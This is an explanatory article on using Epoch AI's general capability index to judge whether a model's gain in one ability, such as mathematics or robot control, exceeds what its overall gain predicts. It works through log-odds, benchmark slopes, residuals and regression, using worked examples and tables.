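# Comparing gains in one ability with gains in a model's general capability score

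## General capability indices and the question they help to answer

A capability index is a single number for an AI model's general capability, which researchers compute from the model's scores on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and most cover a single field, such as mathematics or software repair. Researchers can use an index to compare a model's improvement in one field with its overall improvement, and ask whether the overall improvement accounts for the improvement in that field.

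OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, put the model at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and four ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a version of the index restricted to mathematics benchmarks, Astra scored 170, a record. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a gap of this kind means that the model does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with the higher general score, and less well elsewhere. Whether the four-point gap between Astra's two scores reflects something particular to mathematics depends on what a general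 score of 166 predicts about mathematics performance, and how certain that prediction is.

### Why scores rise together, and why benchmarks wear out

Better models tend to be better at nearly everything. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at operating a computer, by 72.6% to 65.7% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. A developer usually trains one model for all purposes, so more computing power and better training methods improve many skills at once. Different tasks also share skills. A model that has learned to keep track of a long chain of steps will use that in both proofs and programs. Developers' tuning of models to well-known benchmarks also accounts for part of the shared rise. Epoch AI acknowledges that this tuning makes its index overestimate some models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, do it more aggressively. A higher mathematics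 score is therefore weak evidence of a gain specific to mathematics, because the score would probably have gone up anyway.

No single benchmark, however broad, can measure the general rise in capability for long. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0% (or 25% if they are guessing among four options), while a very good model and an even better one both score close to 100%. A benchmark separates models only between these extremes, and models now cross that range quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, they crossed it within a year. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was scoring below 10% in early 2026, and that GPT-5.5 then reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. Astra's score of 98% leaves almost no room for improvement. Researchers call a benchmark in this state saturated,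 meaning that two future models could both score 98% and still differ a great deal in mathematical ability.

An index avoids this problem by combining easy, medium and hard benchmarks into a single scale. It links the benchmarks using models that have been tested on more than one of them.

### From school exams to the ECI formula

The statistics behind the ECI come from educational testing. If two pupils sit different exams, their marks alone do not show who is the better student, because one exam may have been harder. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that testers developed for this problem, uses all the results to estimate the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The ECI treats each benchmark as a single exam question, with a score between 0 and 1 in place of a right or wrong answer.

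The formula, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is a standard one from that family:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability is the model's index value, which Epoch writes as C with a subscript m for the model. Difficulty, written as D with a subscript b for the benchmark, is the index value at which a model should score 50%, so it is on the same scale as capability. Slope, written as the Greek letter α with the same subscript b, sets how fast the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. The function exp raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, which here bends a straight line into an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1.

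Two benchmarks from Epoch's illustration show the effect of the slope. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an index value of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, and 4.6 × 0.21 is about 0.97. Since exp(−0.97) is about 0.38, the model's expected ARC-AGI score is 1 / 1.38, or 72%. The same calculation for WeirdML gives 59%. At an index value of 140, the expected scores are 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML.

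| Index value | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

A ten-point rise in general capability therefore predicts a gain of 47 percentage points on one benchmark and 20 on the other. Someone who saw only the scores might well mistake the larger gain for a breakthrough in abstract puzzles. Epoch AI notes that the slope is related to how much the questions within a benchmark vary in difficulty. If all the puzzles in a set are about equally hard, a model that can solve one will solve most of them with a little more capability, so the curve is steep.

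The formula also shows how benchmarks with no models in common can be placed on one scale. Suppose three benchmarks, X, Y and Z, each have a slope of 0.1, so that a model whose capability is 20 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88% on it. An older model gets 88% on X and 50% on Y, which makes Y 20 points harder than X. A newer model gets 88% on Y and 50% on Z, so Z is 20 points harder than Y, and the newer model is 20 points more capable than the older one. Z is then 40 points harder than X, although neither model has taken both. Real results never fit this exactly, so Epoch looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all of them at once.

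### What goes in, and what fixes the scale

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded and some of its safety researchers helped to write. The index itself belongs to Epoch, which publishes the code. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and keeps some older ones so that the scale also covers weaker models. Some of the scores come from developers' own reports, and developers can choose which results to publish. Epoch tries to offset this with its own test runs and with independent leaderboards, which include both favorable and unfavorable results.

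A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to get an index value. The range is limited because of the S-curve, on which a score of 99% shows that a model is well above the benchmark but not by how much. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index depends on how Epoch treats perfect scores. Epoch fits the index using only benchmark results, without release dates or training compute, so a trend in the index over time is a finding, not a result of the method's assumptions.

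The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Doubling all these values and halving all the slopes would also leave them unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the zero and the unit by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150, which makes one index point a twentieth of the distance between them. A value such as 166 has meaning only in relation to other values on the scale. Epoch regards the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Other quantities need not be linear in index points. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR measures.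 The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time.

The estimates are fairly noisy. In a table that Epoch AI compiled before Astra's release, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Separate intervals this wide can make a two-point lead look less certain than it is, because some errors push both models' scores in the same direction. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gave better comparisons as one reason for Epoch's change of method in the autumn of 2026. A Bayesian model yields a probability distribution for every quantity it estimates, so it can also give the probability that one model is ahead of another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%, and more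 capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%.

Any model's value can shift when Epoch refits the index, even if the model has no new results. A new model's scores can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which changes the value of every model tested on it. Astra stood at 166 in Lee's analysis and at 169 in November, when Bogaart and colleagues announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. The new method moved the stronger models by only about one point on average, so new results probably explain part of Astra's three-point rise. Comparisons are therefore more reliable when both values come from the same edition of the index, because the difference between a September value and a November value may partly reflect the refit.

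According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Claude Fable 5.2 and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top two places. Hong also gave these two and four other models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. Because the index summarises benchmarks, it misses what they fail to measure. It can also understate the ability of a specialised model. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, scores 96, while Yi-34B, a general model of about the same size and the same release date, scores 117. The programming model could still be good at programming despite its low score. The ECI is not the only general index. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, has its own, on which Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53.

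### Three questions that sound alike

When people say that a model has "jumped" in mathematics, they may have any of three comparisons in mind, and the answers can differ.

One comparison is with the ability's own past trend, such as whether mathematics is improving faster than it used to. This requires dates but no index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's time horizon began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024, and that the ECI itself began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. An ability can therefore improve much faster than its past trend while general capability does too, and the break in its trend is then no evidence that anything happened to that ability in particular.

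Another comparison is between a model's level and the level that its index value predicts. The difference is the residual. A model at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI, and if it scores 85% it has a positive residual. (The usual unit for residuals is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because a percentage point is harder to win near the top of the scale than in the middle.)

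The last comparison is between a model's gain on a benchmark and the gain that the index predicts. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. If it goes from 25% to 85% instead, the extra 13 percentage points are the excess gain. Excess gain equals the new model's residual minus the old model's residual. A model can therefore have a large residual and no excess gain, for example if its developer's models have always been strong in mathematics. There can also be an excess gain when the new model's residual is zero, if the old model scored below its prediction.

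Astra, OpenAI's new model, scores 170 in mathematics and 166 overall. These scores show that it is better at mathematics than it is overall, but not whether that lead has grown. If GPT-5.6 Sol already scored four points higher in mathematics than overall, the lead is unchanged.

Robot control is a more recent example, and it is harder to interpret. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, and that its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 64.9%. The index gain was also large, at about ten points, though the two values (164 and 174) come from different editions of the index. If RoboDojo scores rose as steeply with the index as ARC-AGI scores do, ten points would take a model from 27.6% to about 76%, which is more than Fable 5.2 achieved. If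 they rose as gradually as WeirdML scores do, the predicted score would be about 46%, and Fable 5.2's result would be striking. The rise may be gradual, since GPT-6 Astra ranks above Fable 5.1 on the index but scored only 29.8% on RoboDojo. However, Astra may instead be poor at robotics for its level. Three models are too few to establish how steeply RoboDojo scores rise with the index, so we can't tell whether Fable 5.2 improved more than its index gain would predict.

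### Who needs the answer

The question matters most to evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If the ability to write such attacks follows general capability, evaluators can anticipate it by noting the index value at which it first appears in the leading closed models and watching open-weight models approach that value. They can also measure the lag. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM 5.3, came out in June 2026 with an ECI of 152, about seven months after the best closed model had passed that level. If the ability does not follow general capability, such a forecast can be falsely reassuring, and evaluators have to test every model directly. The ECI is also an uncertain guide here because its pool contains almost no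 cybersecurity benchmarks, so any prediction about hacking rests on results from other fields.

A general index is useful to forecasters because it draws on far more data than any single benchmark. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, appeared. Models without that feature had been improving by 6 points a year. If an ability keeps to its predicted curve, forecasters can apply the current trend to it. The best model should then reach 50% in about a year on a benchmark whose difficulty is 14 points above today's best score, if the pace holds, which it may not. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. An ability that has repeatedly gained more than the index predicts needs a separate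 forecast.

Developers want to know whether targeted training worked. If a team trains a model on extra mathematics and its mathematics score goes up, the team has learned little, because the score would have risen with general improvement anyway. The clean test is to train the model both with and without the extra material, but this is expensive for a large model and impossible for outsiders. Excess gain is a cheaper substitute, but it can mislead in both directions. Fable 5.2 improved at controlling robots even on tasks it had no explicit training for, so if that gain turns out to be excessive, training on those tasks cannot explain it. Training on mathematics, meanwhile, may improve a model's reasoning in other fields, which raises the index and therefore the predicted mathematics score. The excess gain is then close to zero even though the training worked, perhaps better than the team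 hoped.

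## What an index point means in odds of success

An excess gain is the difference between two improvements, which may start from very different scores. If one model goes from 25% to 72% on a benchmark and another goes from 88% to 98%, it isn't obvious which has improved more. The ECI formula suggests comparing them in odds of success, as a few lines of algebra show.

Write p for the expected score and x for slope × (capability − difficulty), so that the formula becomes p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The chance of failure is the remainder, 1 − p, which works out as exp(−x) / (1 + exp(−x)). Dividing the chance of success by the chance of failure gives the odds: the two denominators cancel and leave 1 / exp(−x), which equals exp(x). Taking the natural logarithm gives

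log-odds of success = slope × (capability − difficulty)

In log-odds the S-curve is a straight line. Each index point adds the same amount, the slope, whether the model starts at 5% or at 95%. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the underlying number, so each index point multiplies the odds by the same factor. The odds double once the additions reach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693:

index points needed to double the odds = 0.693 / slope

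### How many points double the odds

ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, so a model with that index value has even odds of success on each. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21, which means the odds double every 3.3 points (0.693 / 0.21). A model at 148.7 should succeed twice for every failure on ARC-AGI (67%), and a model at 152 should succeed four times for every failure (80%). WeirdML's slope is 0.08, so the odds double every 8.7 points, and a model needs an index value of about 154 to reach 67% and about 163 to reach 80%.

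The table in Epoch AI's account of its method offers a check. It puts the distance from an expected score of 20% to one of 80% at about 13 points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At 20% the odds are 1 to 4, and at 80% they are 4 to 1, which is sixteen times as high, or exactly four doublings. Four times 3.3 is 13.2, and four times 8.7 is 34.8. (The agreement confirms only the arithmetic, since the table comes from the same formula.)

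So the number of index points that doubles the odds of success varies between benchmarks, even within one field. Epoch AI has published index values alongside scores on three mathematics benchmarks for models released up to September 2025: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems), and the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. For each benchmark, comparing two models about 20 index points apart gives a rough estimate of how many points double the odds.

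| Benchmark | Models compared (index values) | Scores | Gain in percentage points | Doublings of the odds | Index points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2-7B (98.4) and Mixtral 8x7B (118.3) | 17% and 74% | 57 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) | 7% and 87% | 80 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) | 1% and 25% | 24 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

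A slope estimated from only two models is unreliable, and a different pair would give somewhat different rates. The FrontierMath row is especially uncertain because the 1% is rounded. If the true score was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the number of doublings is between about 4.5 and 6.

Before Epoch puts the index on its familiar scale, it fits the model on a raw scale where the geometric mean of the benchmarks' slopes is 1. One raw unit therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on a benchmark of average slope. This average rate depends on which benchmarks are in the pool, so someone studying a particular ability needs the slope of the benchmark that measures it.

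### Why percentage points mislead

Suppose a model's odds of success keep doubling from a starting score of 20%. Its score rises to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%. On a benchmark that follows the formula, each doubling takes the same number of index points, but the gains in percentage points are 13, 17, 17, 13, 9 and 5. On a plot of the scores, progress would appear to speed up, hold steady and then slow down.

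The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks in the table above. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the score rose by 80 percentage points on the competition problems and by 24 on FrontierMath, so the first gain looks more than three times as large. Measured in doublings of the odds of success, the gains are 6.5 and 5.0. Most of the apparent difference came from where the models were on each curve.

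Near the ends of the scale, changes in odds match how people already tend to compare scores. Doubling the odds nearly doubles a very low score, as in a rise from 1% to 2%, and nearly halves the failures when a score is very high, as in a rise from 98% to 99%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, scores rose from about 75% for GPT-5.5 to 88% for Claude Fable 5 and 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The first step was larger in percentage points, but it multiplied the odds by only 2.4, while the second multiplied them by 6.7. The 6.7 figure rests on very few failures, and log-odds magnify noise near the top of the scale. Under the noise formula Epoch uses in its fit, the same benchmark is about 3.6 times as noisy in log-odds at 98% as at 50%.

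An experiment with image-reading models shows how the ceiling on accuracy can distort a comparison. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how much hints improved accuracy in 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The hints added an average of 0.98 percentage points where the model already scored at least 85%, and 6.17 points in the other 13 combinations. The smaller gain may largely reflect how few errors were left to correct. When the researchers divided each gain by the errors the model made without hints, the link between gains and starting accuracy became weak and statistically insignificant. The share of errors removed behaves much like odds near the top of the scale. It works less well near the bottom, where a model that goes from 1% to 2% doubles its successes but removes only about a hundredth of its errors.

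Effects on log-odds can also be added together, which is the reason *Instruction Capacity* (2026) gives for using them. That paper measures how language models cope as their instruction load grows. It treats every trial as a success or a failure and expresses each influence as an amount added to the log-odds, so readers can compare all the influences in one unit and convert any of them into a multiple of the odds. The paper compares loads, not successive models, but the same reasoning applies to progress between models. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' judgements of AI output on labour-market tasks, represents that progress as a shift in log-odds.

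Residuals use the same unit. The model in the earlier example, which scores 85% on ARC-AGI where its index value of 150 predicts 72%, has odds of 5.7 against a predicted 2.6. The residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio between them, which is about 2.2, giving 0.77. Dividing by the slope of 0.21 converts this to 3.7 index points, so the model did as well on the puzzles as expected of a model with an index value of 153.7. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, the same residual would equal 9.6 points. A lead in index points can therefore look large simply because the benchmark's slope is shallow.

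### The comparison with Elo ratings

Chess ratings use the same arithmetic. In the Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent, counting a draw as half a win, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The odds are 10^(d/400), and they double about every 120 points, because 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 120.4. A player 120 points ahead should score about two points for each one the opponent scores, and a player 240 points ahead should score about four.

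Epoch AI likens its index to Elo in that neither has a maximum. Gaining 120 Elo points doubles a player's odds against any opponent, from a beginner to a grandmaster. An index point also multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor within one benchmark, but that factor varies between benchmarks. The 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 multiplies the expected odds on ARC-AGI by 67, equivalent to about 730 Elo points, and on WeirdML by 5, equivalent to about 280.

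Epoch could have removed the difference by giving every benchmark the same slope. Educational testers call this version of item response theory the Rasch model. In it, a one-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. But the model fits badly when questions differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones, as AI benchmarks plainly do.

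### Doubling a time horizon is a different thing

At launch, Epoch remarked that five index points went roughly with a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is not the same as a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula, five points multiply the odds by 2.9 on ARC-AGI and by 1.5 on WeirdML, but we can't work out from either figure how the odds change for a task of a given length.

METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve of success against task length. *BRIDGE* (2026) helps explain why adding points to an index multiplies the time horizon. The paper fits an item response model with a difficulty for each task, and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. If each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, each fixed gain in capability multiplies the task length a model can manage by the same factor.

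How much the odds change depends on how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon, meaning that it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, and that it succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks. On the usual curve, its odds of success are then inversely proportional to task length. If its horizon doubles to two hours, its odds on one-hour tasks also double, and its success rate rises from 50% to 67%. If success instead falls off more slowly, so that the model reaches 80% only on tasks of just under four minutes, its odds are inversely proportional to the square root of task length. Doubling the horizon then multiplies the odds on one-hour tasks by 1.4, which raises the success rate to 59%. The horizon would have to quadruple for those odds to double.

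When the curve of success rate against task length is flat, a modest gain in success rate can look like a dramatic gain in time horizon. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* notes this about its own results and mainly states progress as a change in success rates. It found success rising at a similar pace on short and long tasks, and calculated doubling times of 2.4 and 1.6 months for task length. *BRIDGE* estimated about six months. The two used different tasks and different standards of success, so the curve may not explain the whole gap, and a reader can't tell from the doubling times alone how much it does explain.

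### The odds of an average

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so the odds calculated from it are the odds of success on a task drawn at random from the set. They are not the odds on any particular task, and the two don't change at the same rate.

Doubling a model's odds of success on every task can raise the odds calculated from its average score by much less. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and a model succeeds at the hard one 10% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time. Its successor has double the odds on both. The odds on the hard task rise from 1:9 to 2:9, which is an 18.2% success rate, and the odds on the easy task rise from 9:1 to 18:1, which is 94.7%. The average score rises from 50% to 56.5%, so the odds calculated from it rise from 1 to only about 1.3. If both tasks had started at 50%, the average would have risen to 67%, and its odds would have doubled too.

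Combining tasks of different difficulty flattens a benchmark's slope. If each of the two tasks had ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the benchmark made from them would have a slope of about 0.08 around its midpoint, the same as WeirdML's. A low slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that success on the individual tasks depends only weakly on capability.

It also means that the logistic curve can only approximate such a benchmark, even when it describes each task perfectly. If the odds on both tasks double again, the odds of the average rise by a factor of 1.37, and with the next doubling by 1.51. The score rises faster than a straight line in log-odds because the easy task is close to its maximum and further gains come increasingly from the hard one. An analyst who had fitted a single slope to the early results would find an excess gain in the average that doesn't occur on either task. Someone with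 results for individual tasks can avoid the problem by modelling each task and then averaging. *Instruction Capacity* does this for groups of trials. It estimates how far each request shifts the log-odds, then averages the resulting chances of success to get the overall share.

### Does the scale have a natural unit?

Everything so far assumes a logistic curve. One could object that this curve is a choice, and that it determines the size of an index point. The formula assumes that going from 20% to 33% takes exactly as much capability as going from 80% to 89%, because each doubles the odds. The scores alone don't establish this. If the curve that connects capability to scores, which statisticians call the link function, had another shape, the distances between models would be different.

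Part of the arbitrariness is harmless. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a capability number for each model to build a price index for AI services, and notes that the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary and don't affect the result. The same is true of the ECI's anchors at 130 and 150.

Uneven stretching is more troublesome. If the index were relabelled so that every distance above 150 doubled, a model at 160 would move to 170, and one at 165 would move to 180. The models would keep their order. If the benchmark curves were stretched along with the labels, every predicted score would stay the same, so the data would fit equally well. The curves would no longer be logistic, but that shape was only an initial assumption. Yet progress beyond 150 would look twice as fast. The predictions go wrong if an analyst changes the labels but keeps the old curve. On the original scale, a model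 at 160 should score about 96% on ARC-AGI. Putting its new label of 170 into the old formula gives 99.4%. If the model scored 97%, it would be ahead of the first prediction and behind the second.

The ECI assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. It is hard to see why chess puzzles, science questions and long programming jobs should all relate to general capability in this way. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the data determine the order of the models but not much about the distances between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents the curve as a simplification. It starts from the idea that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy or too hard, and uses an S-curve to smooth the corners. The paper adds that benchmark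 scores tend to follow a rough S-shape as computing power grows and as time passes. That supports some kind of S-curve but doesn't establish which one.

### Comparing models at the same index value

The objection is serious for questions such as whether capability is accelerating, because those depend on distances between index values. It matters less for a residual, which compares a model with others at the same index value, because models that share a value still share it after any stretching of the scale. The comparison needs an index that ranks models in the right order and a curve that fits the narrow benchmark well around that value.

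Epoch's mathematics data happen to include a cluster that makes this concrete. Six models have index values between 136.2 and 136.5. Their scores on the competition problems are far apart:

| Model | Index value | OTIS Mock AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended thinking) | 136.2 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (without extended thinking) | 136.3 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 136.2 | 38% |
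| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 136.5 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 136.4 | 51% |

The last model, which learned from the output of a reasoning model, has 3.7 times the odds of the first. No change of link function that keeps these six models together can close that gap. Errors in the index values could, but they would have to be large, because the gap is equivalent to almost six index points at the rough rate of 3.1 points per doubling of the odds. These two models are the extremes of the group, so comparing them makes the case look slightly stronger than it is.

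The reply is weaker for excess gains, because they compare residuals at two different places on the curve. Suppose a developer's old model scored 55% where its index value predicted 50%, and its new model scores 93% where the prediction is 90%. The lead over the prediction has shrunk from 5 to 3 percentage points but grown from 0.20 to 0.39 in log-odds. Both models beat their predictions in either unit, but whether the excess gain is positive depends on the unit. If the old model was at or below its prediction and the new one is above it, the excess gain is positive in any sensible unit.

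The reply is weakest for record-setting models, which attract the most interest. When Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the index, no earlier model had scored that high, so a prediction for it had to extend the curve beyond the data. Suppose that on some benchmark the earlier models fit a logistic curve with a slope of 0.1, scoring 12% at an index value of 140, 27% at 150 and 50% at 160. A complementary log-log curve, which is a lopsided S-curve, can match the scores at 150 and 160 and miss the one at 140 by only one percentage point. It would be hard to tell the two curves apart using real data, but at 174 the logistic curve predicts 80% and the complementary log-log curve predicts 88%. A new model that scored 84% would be four points above the first prediction and four points below the second.

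An analyst can check how much a result depends on the curve by rerunning the analysis with a different one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which splits the growth of benchmark scores into the effects of scale, shared technical progress and individual companies, does this for the MMLU-Pro test, using an asymmetric version of the log-odds. For the ECI, an analyst could refit the whole index with several link functions and recalculate the residuals each time. If an excess vanished under a slightly different curve, it would deserve little trust. Surviving the refits would be less conclusive, because every refit would still assume that all benchmarks share a shape, and that assumption could account for part of the excess.

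## Regressing one ability on a general index

The ECI formula predicts scores only for benchmarks in Epoch's pool. For other tests, such as RoboDojo or a developer's private hacking exercises, an analyst has to estimate the curve from models that have both an index value and a score on the test. Analysts usually do this with linear regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another. Converting the scores to log-odds turns the S-curve into a straight line, so the fitted line's steepness is the test's slope, and the index value where it crosses zero (even odds) is the test's difficulty.

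### The steps

1. Choose the reference models and leave the new model out. If it took part in the fit, an exceptional score would pull the line upwards and hide part of the excess.
2. Recalculate the index without the narrow benchmark. Otherwise a high score on that benchmark raises the model's index value, which in turn raises the prediction. The ECI's underlying scores are public, benchmark by benchmark, in the data released with *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability.
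3. Convert the scores on the narrow benchmark to log-odds. If the outcome is a time horizon, take its logarithm instead.
4. Fit the line, and record how far the reference models typically fall from it.
5. Use the line to predict the new model's score, with a prediction interval. A 95% prediction interval should contain the score of a single new model 95% of the time. It is wider than the confidence interval for the line, which covers only the average score of models at that index value.
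6. Read off the residual in log-odds, do the same for the model's predecessor, and subtract to get the excess gain.

Before converting multiple-choice scores to log-odds, the analyst should rescale them so that guessing earns zero, as the ECI does. On a test with four options, guessing earns 25% on average, so a raw score of 40% becomes 20%, and its log-odds fall from −0.4 to −1.4. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds. *The Price of Intelligence* moves them inwards by a tenth of a percentage point, which gives a perfect score log-odds of 6.9. Moving them by half a point would give 5.3. A perfect score is a poor basis for a residual because its log-odds depend so much on the size of this adjustment.

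The two scores must also come from the same model in comparable settings. According to *Frontier Lag*, the ECI uses a model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. Measuring the single ability in a low-effort run would therefore make the model look weaker at that ability than expected from its index value.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. An analyst has 20 reference models whose index values centre on 150, and their scores on a test of some narrow ability give the line

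log-odds of success = 0.10 × (index − 150)

A new model has an index value of 162. The line predicts log-odds of 0.10 × 12 = 1.2, which is a score of 77%. The model actually scores 90%, or 2.2 in log-odds, so its residual is 1.0. Its odds of success are therefore exp(1.0) ≈ 2.7 times what the index predicts.

To judge whether that is unusual, the analyst needs the size of a typical prediction error. The reference models miss the line by 0.35 on average (their standard deviation around it). The line's own position at 162 is uncertain by 0.15. The new model has few benchmark results so far, and its index value is uncertain by 2 points, roughly the error that the published interval for Claude Fable 5 implies. At a slope of 0.10, 2 points are worth 0.20 in log-odds. Independent errors combine through their squares:

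prediction error = √(0.35² + 0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.43

The residual of 1.0 is 2.3 times this error. The 95% prediction interval runs from 59% to 89%, so a score of 90% falls just outside it. (The calculation is a little cautious, because errors in the reference models' index values already contribute to the 0.35.)

Now suppose that the model's predecessor had an index value of 156 and scored 80%. The line predicts 65%, so the predecessor's residual was already 0.79. The excess gain is therefore only 0.21, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. The developer's models are unusually good at this ability, but the new one has barely increased that advantage. An excess gain is also noisier than a single residual because it contains the errors of two models. If those errors are independent, the combined error here is about 0.57, so a gain of 0.21 can't be distinguished from zero. Any strength the developer's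 models share would cancel in the subtraction, which would make the error somewhat smaller.

Luck matters more when the analyst looks at many abilities. An ordinary model has about a 1% chance of scoring at least 2.3 errors above the prediction on any one ability. Among 20 independent abilities, the chance of at least one such score is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. It rises to 33% if the analyst would also have noticed an equally large shortfall. To keep the chance of a false alarm among 20 abilities at 5%, the analyst would have to raise the threshold to 2.8 errors. Naming the ability of interest before seeing any scores avoids the problem, but most claims about a model's "jump" start from a score that somebody has already noticed.

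### School mathematics and the Qwen coding models

Public data are good enough for a real fit. Epoch AI's table of index values and mathematics scores includes 29 models from 2023 with a score on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Regressing their log-odds on the index gives

log-odds of success = 0.129 × (index − 109.2)

The line accounts for 89% of the variation in the log-odds, and the models' values differ from it by 0.42 on average. The line then predicts scores for Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models that Alibaba released in September 2024.

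| Model | Index value | Predicted score | Actual score | Residual | Multiple of the expected odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 104.2 | 34% | 66% | 1.32 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 109.1 | 49% | 76% | 1.17 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 113.6 | 64% | 84% | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 117.0 | 73% | 89% | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 119.8 | 80% | 91% | 0.95 | 2.6 |

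The 7B model's actual score is above its 95% prediction interval of 42% to 81%. GSM8K is one of the benchmarks used to calculate these index values, so the gaps would probably be even larger if the index excluded it. The smallest model in the family, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 35% against a prediction of 4%. However, its index value of 84.5 is well below that of any model in the fit, so the prediction is very unreliable.

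The residual could have several causes. These models may have had more mathematics in their training, or material close to the test questions. Alternatively, their school mathematics may be ordinary and their index values too low, as can happen with specialised models. The lead also doesn't grow with size. The residual falls from 1.32 for the 1.5B model to 0.95 for the 32B model, so the larger model has a negative excess gain over the smaller one.

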